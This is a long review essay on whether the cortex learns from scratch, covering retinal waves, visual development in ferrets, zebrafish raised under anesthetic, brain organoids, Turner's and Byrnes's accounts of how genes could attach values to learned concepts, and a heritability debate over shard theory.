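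Jang and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 by stimulating pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation. The synapse became stronger when the rate rose from 25 to 50 pulses a second halfway through the cycle. It became weaker when the rate fell from 50 to 25. Constant stimulation at either rate caused no net change. A simple Hebbian rule would predict the most strengthening under constant stimulation at 50 pulses a second, where the neurons are most active together.

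This is good evidence about how a synapse can change, but much weaker evidence about how a whole cortex learns, and the experiment does not establish O'Reilly's claim that no other theory is sufficient. The timing is also unsettled, since *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020), an earlier account of the same mechanism, has outcomes arriving about every 100 milliseconds.

O'Reilly's theory includes most of the innate ingredients on Byrnes's list: a learning rule, a wiring plan and a rhythm. The training signal is the next sensory input, so the cortex can learn a great deal without a teacher. In an interview that Byrnes cites, O'Reilly also endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. The learning rule doesn't require starting from scratch, since it would work just as well with useful initial weights.

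### The case for useful content in the cortex

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that the mind has many evolved modules, each specialized for a problem our ancestors faced. Their best argument is that learning takes time. In Zador's thought experiment, a species that is nearly complete at birth outcompetes one that needs a month to learn. Some problems, such as avoiding predators, also allow few mistakes to learn from. Byrnes can assign the most urgent problems to the brainstem, but it isn't obvious that the brainstem can handle all of them.

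Supporters of "core knowledge" argue that infants and adults share basic representations of things like objects and number. In one experiment that Blumberg and Adolph discuss, newborns heard syllables repeated either 4 or 12 times, then looked longer at a display with the matching number of objects. A string of syllables has little in common with a set of objects except number, so a simple preference for certain sights or sounds wouldn't easily explain the result. A part of the cortex that adults use for number is also active in three-month-olds when the number of objects changes.

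Blumberg and Adolph reply that the cortex can't be directing the infants' eyes at that age. Either structures below the cortex produce the behavior, or looking times are an unreliable guide to what infants understand. They suggest that the activity in the cortex may reflect signals from those lower structures. If a structure below the cortex represents number, newborns have some core knowledge and Byrnes's hypothesis is still true. Liu and colleagues add that adults also use structures below the cortex when they think about number, so finding a skill there in infants doesn't show that it differs from the adult skill.

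Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", comparing the newborn cortex to a pretrained model that is already useful before fine-tuning. Shuvaev and colleagues showed that this is possible in principle, though not that the cortex works this way. Their small "genome" network generated weights that let a network recognize handwritten digits before any further training. The phrase could also mean that evolution found weights that are useless at first but quick to train. Byrnes rejects evolutionary pretraining in the sense of useful innate behavior, but the test of outputs doesn't rule out this other sense.

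Learning is much easier to rule out in chicks than in three-month-old human infants, because chicks can walk soon after hatching and an experimenter can control everything they see until the test. In the study that Khalidi cites, the chicks from circular cages had grown up without corners or long and short walls, so they had no chance to practice using these cues to orient themselves, yet they did as well as the other chicks.

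The result is a problem for Byrnes only if the skill depends on the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex. Even then, the skill might be a bias, like the readiness of rat pups to map any space they enter, rather than content.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Some of this argument is about what "innate module" means. Byrnes has no objection to innate modules, even 50,000 of them, if each is a piece of cortex with its own learning rule and wiring. People can also misunderstand each other by treating the brain as a single learner. Byrnes complains that Zador, and Richards and colleagues, discuss learning and innateness without considering that the cortex and brainstem might differ completely in this respect. A foal's ability to walk within hours of birth shows that the foal has innate skill, but not which part of its brain provides that skill.

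Byrnes's main stated reason for confidence in the hypothesis is that it has helped explain many facts of neuroscience and psychology. That is a good reason for Byrnes to keep using it, but other people can't easily check this evidence without a record of the explanations that failed.

The main factual question is whether any circuit in the cortex does something useful before it has learned to. To show that one does, researchers would need a behavior that helps the animal the first time it occurs, evidence that the animal had no chance to learn it, and a demonstration that it disappears when they silence that part of the cortex without disturbing the rest of the brain. The newborn studies mostly lack the silencing demonstration, and human studies rarely have evidence that there was no chance to learn. A separate factual question is how far the cortex's initial weights depart from randomness.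 A large departure would affect how fast an animal learns even if every output were useless at first. Both questions assume a moment when the cortex has been set up but has not yet learned anything, and Jan asked whether that moment comes when the first synapses form, at birth, or when all the senses have started to work.

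## When does initialization end and learning begin?

An engineer can point to the line of code that sets a network's initial weights, and all of the network's learning comes after it. A brain has no such dividing line, because some neurons start firing while others are still moving into place, and the firing changes how they connect. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Jan asked when a brain is initialized and concluded that initialization and refinement happen together, and that sorting a change into one or the other is a matter of taste. Activity also prunes connections and adds new ones, so a brain's architecture is unfinished when its weights begin to change.

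Even if no single moment separates initialization from learning, experimenters can ask what a circuit is like at a given age and what it needed to reach that state. The visual system is well suited to these questions because the eyes send signals to the brain well before they can see.

### Retinal waves

The retina's ganglion cells send its output to the brain through long fibers. Before an animal can see, neighboring ganglion cells fire in short bursts that spread across part of the retina as a wave, followed by a minute or two of silence. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* (2017) lists turtles, chicks, rats, mice, ferrets, cats and monkeys among the animals that have these waves.

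*A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* (2025) describes three stages of retinal waves in mice. From the sixteenth day of gestation until birth, the waves depend on direct electrical links between cells and on the transmitter acetylcholine. For about ten days after birth, starburst amacrine cells in the retina drive them by releasing acetylcholine, which acts on receptors containing the beta-2 subunit. Bipolar cells then drive the waves by releasing glutamate.

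*Spatiotemporal Features of Retinal Waves Instruct the Wiring of the Visual Circuitry* (Arroyo and Feller, 2016) reviews how retinal waves help organize the fibers that ganglion cells send to the brain. These fibers run to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and head, and to a part of the thalamus that relays signals to the visual cortex. In both places, chemical cues and retinal waves together arrange the fibers. Fibers from neighboring points on the retina end up side by side, forming a map of the retina, and fibers from the two eyes settle in separate zones.

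A Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between cells that fire together, could refine the map. Suppose a neuron in the colliculus receives fibers from cells at positions 10, 11 and 40 on the retina. When a wave crosses positions 10 and 11, the cells there fire and together make the neuron fire, so their connections to it strengthen. The cell at position 40 fires at another time, usually fails to make the neuron fire, and gradually loses its connection. If ganglion cells fired independently, their activity would not show which ones were neighbors. The same rule could separate the inputs from the two eyes, because their waves mostly occur at different times.

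But a circuit might need activity without using its pattern. Researchers call activity "instructive" if its pattern contains information about the finished map, and "permissive" if it only has to reach some minimum level for another process, such as gene regulation, to form the map. The two are hard to tell apart because most ways of altering the waves also change how much the cells fire.

Mice without the beta-2 subunit have blurred retinal maps and overlapping fibers from the two eyes, but the cause is hard to isolate. Early studies reported that these mice had no retinal waves at the relevant age, but *Retinal waves are unlikely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections* (Chalupa, 2009) described robust waves in both of the mutant lines in use. Recordings from isolated retinas varied with the temperature and the surrounding fluid. Later recordings from living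 mice showed infrequent waves that were much larger and faster than normal and tended to occur in both eyes at once. So the mutants have too little activity, the wrong pattern within each eye, and too much synchrony between the eyes, any of which could disrupt the wiring.

Other experiments in mice help to separate the three. The table gives results from Arroyo and Feller's review.

| Manipulation | Separation of the two eyes | Map of the retina |
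|---|---|---|
| No beta-2 anywhere | Impaired | Impaired |
| No beta-2 anywhere, plus a drug that makes waves more frequent | Improved | Still impaired |
| No beta-2 in the retina only, which leaves small, weak waves | Impaired | Normal in areas that serve one eye |
| Artificial stimulation of both eyes at once | Impaired | Normal |

Extra activity improved the separation of the eyes but did not repair the map, so the map depends on more than the amount of firing. In another line of mice, researchers removed beta-2 from both sides of the retina but left it in a central strip. Waves continued in the strip, and fibers from there formed a normal map, while fibers from the sides spread diffusely. Together, these results are good evidence that the local pattern of the waves shapes the map in mice. The evidence from ferrets is less clear. In one experiment, a toxin disrupted their waves, but the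 fibers from the two eyes still separated.

The waves also matter within the retina. In *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development*, Tiriac, Bistrong and colleagues (2022) found that beta-2 mutants lack retinal selectivity for horizontal motion but keep it for vertical motion. Mice with no visual experience develop both kinds of selectivity. The researchers tested several possible reasons for the loss, and none explained it.

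Retinal waves indicate which cells are neighbors, and the growth of the retina has already determined that. They contain no information about particular objects in the outside world. Byrnes suggests they could serve as "fake sensory data", letting a learning algorithm start work before real data arrives.

### What the visual cortex can do at eye opening

Many cells in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular orientation. The examples Jan gave Byrnes came from animals with sutured eyelids, which let some light through and so don't rule out visual experience. *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development* (Roy, Christie and colleagues, 2018) describes a better test, in which ferrets that lived in darkness from before the age when light through the lids can affect the cortex still had orientation-selective cells. So this selectivity can develop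 without any visual experience.

Byrnes asked whether it would also develop without retinal waves. Jan replied that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as much as being born without eyes, and that beta-2 mutants fail to track moving stripes. Even in a ferret raised in the dark, the cortex has received patterned signals from the retina.

The early selectivity is also unreliable from one trial to the next. *The nature-nurture transform underlying the emergence of reliable cortical representations* (Trägenap, Whitney and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings from the visual cortex of ferrets before and after their eyes would normally open. In animals with no visual experience, moving stripes caused strong, well-organized activity, but the same stripes caused a different pattern each time. The preference for orientation was visible mainly in averages over many trials. An animal has to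 act on a single response, so a preference that appears mainly in averages is weak evidence that the newborn cortex could guide behavior. Four days after eye opening, the responses were much more consistent.

Selectivity for the direction of motion develops differently. Ferrets that stay in the dark never acquire it, and neither do those that first see light about two weeks late. In young ferrets that have not yet seen anything, three to six hours of exposure to a moving pattern is enough to produce it. This looks like learning from experience, but Roy and colleagues found that what the cells acquire depends surprisingly little on what the animal sees:

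- A pattern that moved back and forth gave cells no reason to prefer either direction. Each small patch of cortex nevertheless came to prefer the direction toward which it already had a slight bias.
- Some ferrets saw patterns moving at 12.5 degrees per second and others at 50. In both groups, cells went on preferring about 25.
- The researchers made cortical cells sensitive to light and flashed light directly onto the cortex for several hours. Direction selectivity increased, although the flashes contained no motion. Stripes of light moving across the cortex also worked, but the cells did not adopt the direction of the stripes.

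Experience here seems mostly to permit a change whose result the circuit has already largely determined. But when a pattern moved in only one direction, cells without a clear initial bias shifted toward that direction. The training also lasted only a few hours, and a few weeks of it might have a different effect. Age matters too. *An early phase of instructive plasticity before the typical onset* (2020) reports that visual experience can be instructive in ferrets just before the normal time of eye opening. All four animals whose eyes the researchers opened early became more selective for the scrambled pattern used in training.

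That flexibility may be one reason eyelids stay closed. In *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, Griswold and Van Hooser (2025) opened ferrets' eyes on day 25, at least five days early, while retinal waves were still occurring. The animals got eight hours of visual exposure over four days. About a month later, their orientation selectivity was only slightly higher than normal, but many cells responded unusually strongly to slowly changing patterns, and spontaneous firing was greatly elevated on both sides of the brain. In the terms of *Rethinking Innateness*, the eyelids are a constraint on timing because they control when real data is added to internally generated data.

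### A brain that develops without firing

If a circuit works badly after researchers block some of its activity, the missing activity may not be the direct cause, because inputs that are still active can take over the blocked input's connections. In cats, closing one eye lets inputs from the other take over much of the visual cortex, whereas closing both does far less damage. To find out how far a circuit can develop without activity, researchers have to block all of its activity at once.

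In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) kept zebrafish in an anesthetic that blocks action potentials, the electrical pulses neurons use to signal, from 36 hours after fertilization until day six. Young zebrafish turn to follow a moving background, which helps them hold their position in a stream, and the circuits for this behavior form during that period. The researchers then moved the fish to clean water, kept them in the dark between tests, and measured how often they turned in the correct direction.

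| Time since leaving the anesthetic | Correct turns (median) |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 hour | 55% |
| 2 hours | 75% |
| 6 hours | 89% |
| 24 hours | 93% |
| Normally raised fish | 96% |

The improvement might have been rapid learning, so the researchers recorded brain activity as the anesthetic wore off. Cells selective for leftward or rightward motion had their normal selectivity as soon as they began to respond, so the delay probably reflects recovery from the drug. The treatment did some harm, as the fish swam less than half as often as normal ones and some had hunched backs. The drug also left some signaling between cells intact, including spontaneous transmitter release.

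This is about as clear a case of prespecified content as an experiment could provide. It shows that a developing brain can wire up a useful circuit through growth alone, without neural activity. It doesn't refute Byrnes's hypothesis, because the main areas the researchers examined were in the midbrain and hindbrain.

### Calls in the egg and sequences in a dish

The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb found that mallard ducklings recognize the adult call better if they have heard their own calls in the egg. The embryos hear real sounds, but they make those sounds themselves, and a normal embryo can hardly avoid doing so. Their calls differ from the adult's, so they can't simply be memorizing an example. Some of their ability to recognize the adult call must come from the way their auditory system develops. A human newborn's response to its mother's speech also depends on hearing before birth, but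 the information comes from another person.

Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues use Gottlieb's distinction between "predetermined" development, in which the environment only triggers a fixed outcome, and "probabilistic" development, in which it also helps shape the outcome. The ducklings are hard to place in either category because the part of the environment that matters is their own voice.

Brain organoids are small pieces of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. They have no eyes, ears or body, so they have no sensory experience. Van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues reported in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 that neurons in human and mouse organoids fire in structured sequences. In the eight human organoids described in an earlier version of the paper, *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, neurons fired together in bursts lasting a few hundred milliseconds.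 On average, 28 percent of the neurons fired at least twice in every burst, and these neurons fired in roughly the same order from one burst to the next. Slices of newborn mouse cortex had such sequences too. Cultures of mouse neurons that the researchers had separated and allowed to reconnect on a flat surface also fired in bursts, but without the sequences.

So the sequences need tissue that has organized itself as it grew, but not sensory experience. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), goes further and describes "instructions for understanding the world". The recordings don't show that, because a sequence can be regular without representing anything or helping an animal do anything. In the comments under his essay, Byrnes discusses the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's idea that the brain begins with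 a "preexisting dictionary of nonsense words" and that experience gives some of them meaning. Byrnes points out that this is compatible with random initial weights. The organoid sequences may be nonsense words in Buzsáki's sense.

The organoids also don't show that the sequences develop without activity. Some were eight months old, and their own firing could have shaped their connections long before the recordings.

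### Three ways to reach the same weights

Retinal waves have a counterpart in machine learning, where researchers sometimes train a network on generated data before giving it real data. Arroyo and Feller mention a 2014 model by Dähne and colleagues, which applied a learning method to retinal waves and produced units like the "complex cells" of the visual cortex. These cells respond to an edge at one orientation even if it shifts slightly. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky also used generated data when they trained Transformers on artificial languages before English.

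In 1998, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues conceded a limiting case in which any activity drives the weights to one fixed target. Three versions of the two-weight learner, all starting with weights (0, 0), can show how generated data differs from that case.

The ordinary learner is the untied one from before, with a learning rate of 1. The second learner uses the same rule, but an internal generator first gives it two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1. The third learner's rule ignores the target and sets an input's weight to 1 whenever that input is active.

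Each learner then gets two real examples, one for each input. In one world the right answer is x₁ + x₂, and in another it is x₁ − x₂.

| Learner | Before real data | After real data, x₁ + x₂ | After real data, x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Generated data first | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Fixed target | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the first world, all three end with the same weights. The ordinary and fixed-target learners also behave identically throughout, starting out useless and improving with each example. Only in the second world is it clear that the fixed-target learner uses the data just as a cue to change. This could pass for learning because its weights change in response to activity, but the information was in the rule from the start. The generator also builds in information, but real data can correct it.

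In 2022, Jan described the same limiting case, a learning rule that sets every weight to its adult value. Jan also gave a more realistic version, in which a rule turns a fully connected network into a convolutional one by setting many connections to zero. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues had challenged Clark to name a cognitive system that develops regardless of the particular activity it experiences. Direction selectivity in ferrets now comes fairly close, since flashes of light can bring it out. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues could fairly answer that detecting motion is perception and not higher cognition, and the stimulus did influence the cells that had no clear initial bias.

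### Source and process

Asking whether something is "initialized" or "learned" combines the question of where the information came from with the question of what process put it in the weights, and the two can have different answers.

| Example | Where the information came from | How it reached the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish following motion | Inherited | Growth, without action potentials |
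| Fine detail of the retinal map in mice | Layout of the retina, through its waves | Activity-dependent change |
| Direction preference in ferrets | Mostly biases present before sight | Activity-dependent change, which vision sets off |
| Ducklings recognizing the adult call | Inherited tendencies and their own voices | Hearing in the egg |
| Newborns' response to their mother's speech | The mother | Hearing in the womb |
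| Firing sequences in organoids | Organization of the tissue | Growth, perhaps with activity-dependent change |
| Network trained first on an artificial language | The researcher who designed the language | Ordinary training |
| Fixed-target learner | The learning rule | Change that any activity sets off |

The middle column needs more than two categories. The slight biases in a ferret's cortex might come from chemical cues or spontaneous activity, and Roy and colleagues leave this open. Chance is another possible source. Arroyo and Feller describe evidence that the maps in the left and right colliculi of a single animal can differ, even though both sides have the same genes. Random initial weights are the equivalent in a network, since their particular values come from neither the designer nor the data.

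Byrnes's hypothesis depends mainly on the right-hand column. If retinal waves count as training data, a visual cortex that is well organized at birth could still have learned from scratch, even if all the information came from the genome. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because raising an animal in the dark doesn't prevent learning if the retina supplies its own training data. A decisive experiment would have to silence the developing cortex completely and then look for useful output when its activity returned, as Barabási and colleagues did for the zebrafish brain. They note that earlier attempts to block all such activity throughout brain formation were lethal at birth.

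## Can evolution attach a value to a learned concept?

The zebrafish that developed under anesthetic formed a circuit for responding to motion through growth alone. Motion reaches the brain through the eyes, so the growing circuit had a fixed input to connect to. Much of what people care about has no such input. People have to learn what death, debt and reputation are, and nothing in the brain represents them when it first forms. Natural selection may well have favored ancestors who feared death, but genes would still need some way to connect the fear to the learned concept.

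### Turner's argument

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that genes can't make this connection directly. Turner started from a similar problem in AI. Suppose engineers want a system to value trees, and expect it to learn a concept of trees much like ours. Before training, they can't write a program that will count the trees the system is thinking about, because they don't know which units will represent trees or how. The argument about genes runs as follows:

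1. People acquire the concept of death by learning.
2. Genes don't determine in advance which neurons will represent it.
3. A fixed circuit can respond to thoughts of death only if it connects to those neurons.
4. So genes can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays silent otherwise.

The second premise is the most open to dispute. Byrnes, who accepts it, allows that most people may store the concept in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even within the same millimeter, but he doubts that the individual neurons match. Turner also considered whether a concept might always form in the same position relative to others, so that a circuit could locate the concept of a person by its distance from the areas that detect edges and shapes. But in people born blind, those areas take on very different functions. A circuit that relied on the usual layout would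 miss the concept, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone. This is a good objection to that mechanism, but it doesn't show that every concept's position is unpredictable.

Turner once estimated about an 8 percent chance that genes can access several interesting mental events, then lowered it to 3 percent, partly because of Lehrman's work on instinct. Lehrman had argued that a chick's pecking develops from movements it makes inside the egg. His argument is a weak reason to lower the estimate, since pecking doesn't involve a learned concept.

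If the argument is right, genes also can't specify circuits that detect when someone is thinking about family, seeking power or cheating on a partner. They can still specify responses to sensory input, such as Turner's example of a detector for cute faces that takes its input from the retina and triggers a reward. Genes can also influence values indirectly, through the brain's architecture, training signals and hyperparameters. Turner's argument requires only that the concept in question be learned from scratch, not that the whole cortex learn that way.

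### What counts as direct?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that words like "inaccessible" were too strong for such a complicated subject. People might describe the same method as either roundabout or direct specification, so Ngo couldn't tell whether the disagreement was about the brain or the wording. Turner pointed to the definition in the fourth step, under which a circuit is direct only if the genes themselves make it fire for the right thoughts.

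Another reader suggested that genes could get around the obstacle by specifying a concept through a few rough examples instead of its location. Death, for instance, follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. A circuit could search the finished brain for whatever best fits that description. Turner replied that genes would also have trouble locating concepts such as illness and sleep, and considered the idea unlikely. Quintin Pope, who works with Turner, added that children often have to hear from adults that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. If the aversion were hard-wired, Pope would expect it to appear as soon as a child grasped the concept.

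Another reader argued that the essay ignored evolutionary history. Animals had systems for controlling hunger, danger and reproduction long before they had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, it received signals about the state of the body from those older systems and learned to predict them. Thinking about a threatening person with a weapon therefore sets off the old fear response without a dedicated connection to the concept of a weapon. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this history, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

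A third reader suggested a different test, which was whether a gene could change how its carriers think about power without having any other noticeable effect. Pope answered that the mechanism would still matter, because AI researchers might be able to copy it.

Under Turner's definition, the conclusion is fairly safe but narrow. It rules out a fixed connection to a learned concept, but not an inherited tendency, found in nearly everyone, to learn a particular value. Some values may need no special tendency. Pope points out that people would hate to have an arm turned into a balloon animal because they can work out what they would lose, even though no such aversion could have evolved. They can also work out what they would lose by dying.

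### From a crude cue to a learned value

Byrnes calls this difficulty the "symbol grounding problem". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026; first version 2024) describes a person's understanding of the world as a large, unlabeled data structure. Some of its states, such as the one that represents being insulted, must somehow trigger the right innate reaction.

Byrnes's solution starts with a cue that a fixed circuit can detect. A diving bird looks to a mouse like a dark shape expanding in the upper part of its visual field. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes argues that genes can't rely on the visual cortex to detect this shape, because which neurons will learn the pattern isn't settled in advance. The mouse's escape reflex can instead rely on the superior colliculus, which innately processes visual input on its own. On this account, an animal needs both visual systems,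 though some writers regard having two as a clumsy accident of evolution.

So far the mouse has a reflex, and nothing in it depends on a concept. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* adds a learned predictor, which Byrnes explains using fear of spiders. Applied to the mouse, the steps would be:

1. The brainstem detects the expanding shape and makes the mouse flee.
2. It also sends a training signal to a predictor, which receives input from many cells in the cortex.
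3. The predictor strengthens its connections from cells whose activity helps to predict the signal, and weakens the others.
4. Later, the predictor's own output can set off the reaction, even if no shape is expanding overhead.

A small calculation shows why the predictor doesn't need advance information about where a concept will form. Suppose it has two inputs. One is active when the mouse sees or remembers a hawk, including a distant hawk that doesn't trigger the innate detector. The other is active when the mouse sees grass. Both weights start at 0 and change by the same rule as in the two-weight example, with a learning rate of 0.5. The signal is 1 when a hawk dives and 0 otherwise.

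| Event | Active inputs | Signal | Prediction | New weights (hawk, grass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk dives | Hawk, grass | 1 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Quiet moment | Grass | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.25 |
| Hawk dives | Hawk, grass | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63, 0.38 |
| Quiet moment | Grass | 0 | 0.38 | 0.63, 0.19 |

If this pattern continues, the weights approach 1 for the hawk and 0 for grass. In another mouse, a different cell might represent hawks, and the same rule would strengthen that cell's connection instead. The genes have to specify the cue, the rule and a rough bundle of inputs, but not which cell represents hawks.

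If the mouse remembers a hawk while safe in its burrow, the hawk input is active but the signal is 0, so the rule would cut the hawk's weight in half. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem prevents this by setting the predictor's learning rate to zero, or nearly so, unless the animal is paying attention to what it sees. Memories can then trigger the fear without weakening it.

In this theory, attention also determines which thoughts the predictor learns to associate with fear. Someone might be daydreaming about a pop star when a spider runs across the floor. If the daydream continued, the predictor would attach fear to the pop star. The brainstem therefore forces attention onto the spider, and the predictor learns from thoughts about its shape, its web and the corner of the basement where it appeared. Later, just hearing that a spider is behind them can frighten the person. The innate cue is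 crude, so a centipede may trigger it while a motionless, odd-looking venomous spider does not.

A fear response alone doesn't make a person avoid something across many situations, as a value would. Asterisk's essay *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains Byrnes's theory of how such a value could develop. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, including one that estimates how rewarding a thought is overall. Because people can imagine a plan before carrying it out, this estimate can lead them to reject a plan that involves spiders long before they see one.

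The value attaches to whatever predicts the training signal, which may not be what made the cue useful to the animal's ancestors. Jacob Cannell, who proposed a similar mechanism called "proxy matching", gives imprinting as an example. He says a chick's innate circuit detects little more than a large moving thing that stays nearby. This is normally a parent, and the chick learns to recognize that parent in detail. If the only such thing is a human or a glider, the chick imprints on it.

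Some evidence supports parts of this route. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), whose work Asterisk describes, proposed a model with an innate detector for one object making another move. The model uses this cue to learn what hands look like, then uses hands to learn where people are looking. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. Separate predictors would need a similar arrangement to receive separate training signals. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits the idea that most of the specific instructions that evolved are in those regions, though a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells do.

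### Birdsong

The imaginary bird in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* has an innate standard for a good song, specified by its genes, but it has to practice to learn the movements that produce one.

In the real songbirds that Asterisk describes, the standard is learned too. A young bird listens to an older tutor, memorizes the song and then practices thousands of times. Certain dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note was closer to or further from the remembered song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal, so the performance stays fixed. The drive to copy an older bird seems to be innate, as do the mechanisms for comparing notes with the memory and for turning correction off.

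This is probably the clearest natural case of an innate drive aimed at learned content, since no gene describes the tutor's particular song. It also suggests a way around Turner's second premise. If the memory always forms in the same circuit, genes can wire the comparison to that circuit, whatever song it stores. Genes can therefore target a concept with unpredictable content if its location is predictable. But a dedicated place for songs seems much easier to evolve than one for each abstract idea a person might learn, so this exception may not extend very far.

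### Other people's feelings

Byrnes developed his theory mainly to explain why people care about each other. Innate circuits respond to faces, voices and other signs of people, and turn on a signal that means roughly "thinking of another human". Learned predictors can turn on the same signal when no one else is present.

It is harder to explain how the brainstem could get information about what the other person feels. Suppose an employee's boss, Zoe, walks in looking tense. One predictor of the employee's arousal, or bodily alertness, uses visual information and has learned that meetings with Zoe are stressful. Another uses the cortex's model of bodily feelings and has learned, only from the employee's own body, that a feeling of tension goes with real arousal. Byrnes proposes that when the "other human" signal comes on, the employee's attention to their own body lapses for a fraction of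 a second. The model of bodily feelings then settles into whatever fits the employee's other thoughts, which are about Zoe. If Zoe seems tense, the second predictor signals tension, and the brainstem treats that tension as Zoe's.

A fixed circuit can then turn this report into a reward. Leaving out some complications, its size is

f × a × p,

where p is how much pleasure the other person seems to feel, with displeasure counting as negative. The term f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how much arousal the encounter causes, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. A friend's pain gives a negative result, which Byrnes identifies with compassion. An enemy's pain gives a positive one, which he identifies with spite. The same circuit could make people want to be liked. Someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at, so any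 pleasure the circuit picks up at that moment is often pleasure about that person.

The theory predicts that social instincts respond to what others seem to feel, but not directly to what they see or think. This is because the brainstem has its own signals for pain and arousal, but not for learned concepts such as a saxophone.

Byrnes says he becomes less confident as the paper goes on. He is sure of the innate cues and learned predictors but calls the specific social circuits speculative. He cites a 2014 experiment in which rats freed trapped companions, but only if they were on friendly terms. He acknowledges that the rats didn't need to read each other's feelings to do this, because a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He doesn't know exactly where the "other human" signal or the friend-or-enemy neurons are, so the formula is a proposal about what a circuit might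 compute.

In *Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers (3 hypotheses)* (2025), Byrnes applies the theory to attraction. His first hypothesis is that innate visual detectors respond directly to another person's appearance. The second is that the brain briefly uses its model of its own body to represent the size and shape of someone else's, and innate circuits then assess the result. The third is that a jump in arousal on noticing someone contributes to attraction, especially in women.

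The arousal hypothesis is the most relevant to Turner's argument. No fixed circuit could recognize fame or wealth, but a person who has learned that someone could change their life will feel aroused in that person's presence. Genes would only need to connect arousal to attraction. Byrnes says he wrote the essay quickly without studying the literature thoroughly, and he assumes that some stereotypes from his own culture are universal. His most striking evidence is an anecdote from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who thought she was attracted to a man on a date but turned out to have the flu. This might show arousal causing attraction, as Byrnes believes, or Barrett misreading her symptoms.

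### What can heritability decide?

In late 2022, Pope and Turner presented "shard theory", which holds that human values are learned rules of thumb, each active in particular situations. Simple, innate reward circuits start this learning. The theory's first assumption is that most brain circuits begin mostly random and learn from scratch.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that this was close to a blank-slate theory and that behavior genetics contradicted it. Miller cited these estimates, among others:

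| Trait | Heritability |
|---|---|
| 17,804 human traits in twin studies, average | 0.49 |
| Political values | About 0.40 |
| Five major personality traits | About 0.40 |
| Intelligence in infancy | About 0.20 |
| Intelligence in adulthood | About 0.80 |
| Animal behavior, average of 476 estimates | 0.24 |

Miller added that moral, religious, sexual and economic values are heritable too, and that growing up in the same family usually has little effect on them. Miller argued that if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth, their influence should fade with age, but for intelligence and some other traits it grows.

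Miller also argued that if genes had to "scan" a finished adaptation to encode it, evolution could never have produced a heart or a retina. This misses Turner's point, which is about how a circuit finds a concept that the brain has learned, something a growing heart doesn't have to do.

The blank-slate label surprised Pope, who guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, values included. Pope and Turner both said their claim was about how genes influence values, not how much. Turner compared values to mathematical skill, which is heritable but probably has no dedicated innate circuit, because our ancestors had little use for it. Genes might instead alter learning rates in the regions that come to handle mathematics, or how neurons there first connect.

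The same goes for values. Genes that affect taste can make someone fond of a particular brand of chocolate, though nobody has a gene for the brand. A stronger innate curiosity drive, which is a difference in training signals, could lead someone toward science. Byrnes gives a similar explanation for why the influence of genes grows with age. A child whose reward circuits would make authoritarian ideas appealing can't adopt those ideas before hearing them, and an adult has had many more chances to hear them. Reward circuits can also change during normal development, as the sex drive does at puberty.

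Shard theory allows genetic differences to affect people's values, so high heritability doesn't refute it. High heritability also doesn't show whether a gene acts through a reward circuit, a learning rate or a wired-in concept, since all three would make relatives more alike. In *Heritability*, Byrnes notes that even divorce is heritable, presumably because genes affect personality and looks. He also repeats the sociologist Christopher Jencks's example of a hypothetical society that starves and bullies red-haired children, where genes for red hair would look like genes for low IQ.

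Low heritability doesn't settle the matter either, because a fear wired into everyone could have a heritability near zero, as having two legs does. Twin studies usually compare people within a single culture, so they can't measure what the culture contributes to everyone's values.

Moore and Shenk (2016) go further in *The heritability fallacy*, arguing that heritability is of little use except in very rare cases, because we already know that genes influence every human trait. That seems too strong, since the figures on family environment help us assess some theories of upbringing. But to decide between Turner and Miller, researchers would need to find the genetic variants behind a value, then work out where in the brain they act and at what age.

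Miller's broader reply was that biologists have learned a lot about behavior by asking what problem it evolved to solve, without knowing the neural wiring behind it. Turner agreed that evolution shapes people to avoid death, but said this doesn't reveal the mechanism. If frogs could learn about a dangerous current but evolution had no way to make them fear it, biologists might never notice the missing fear among the successful adaptations.

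### Is there value-laden wiring in the cortex?

Evidence of innate values in the cortex itself would be a more serious problem for shard theory. Miller pointed to brain-imaging studies that found genetic influences on structure and function throughout the cortex. In one, genes influenced the pattern of connections among 39 cortical regions more than family environment did. Others found that the distribution of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibers, is heritable.

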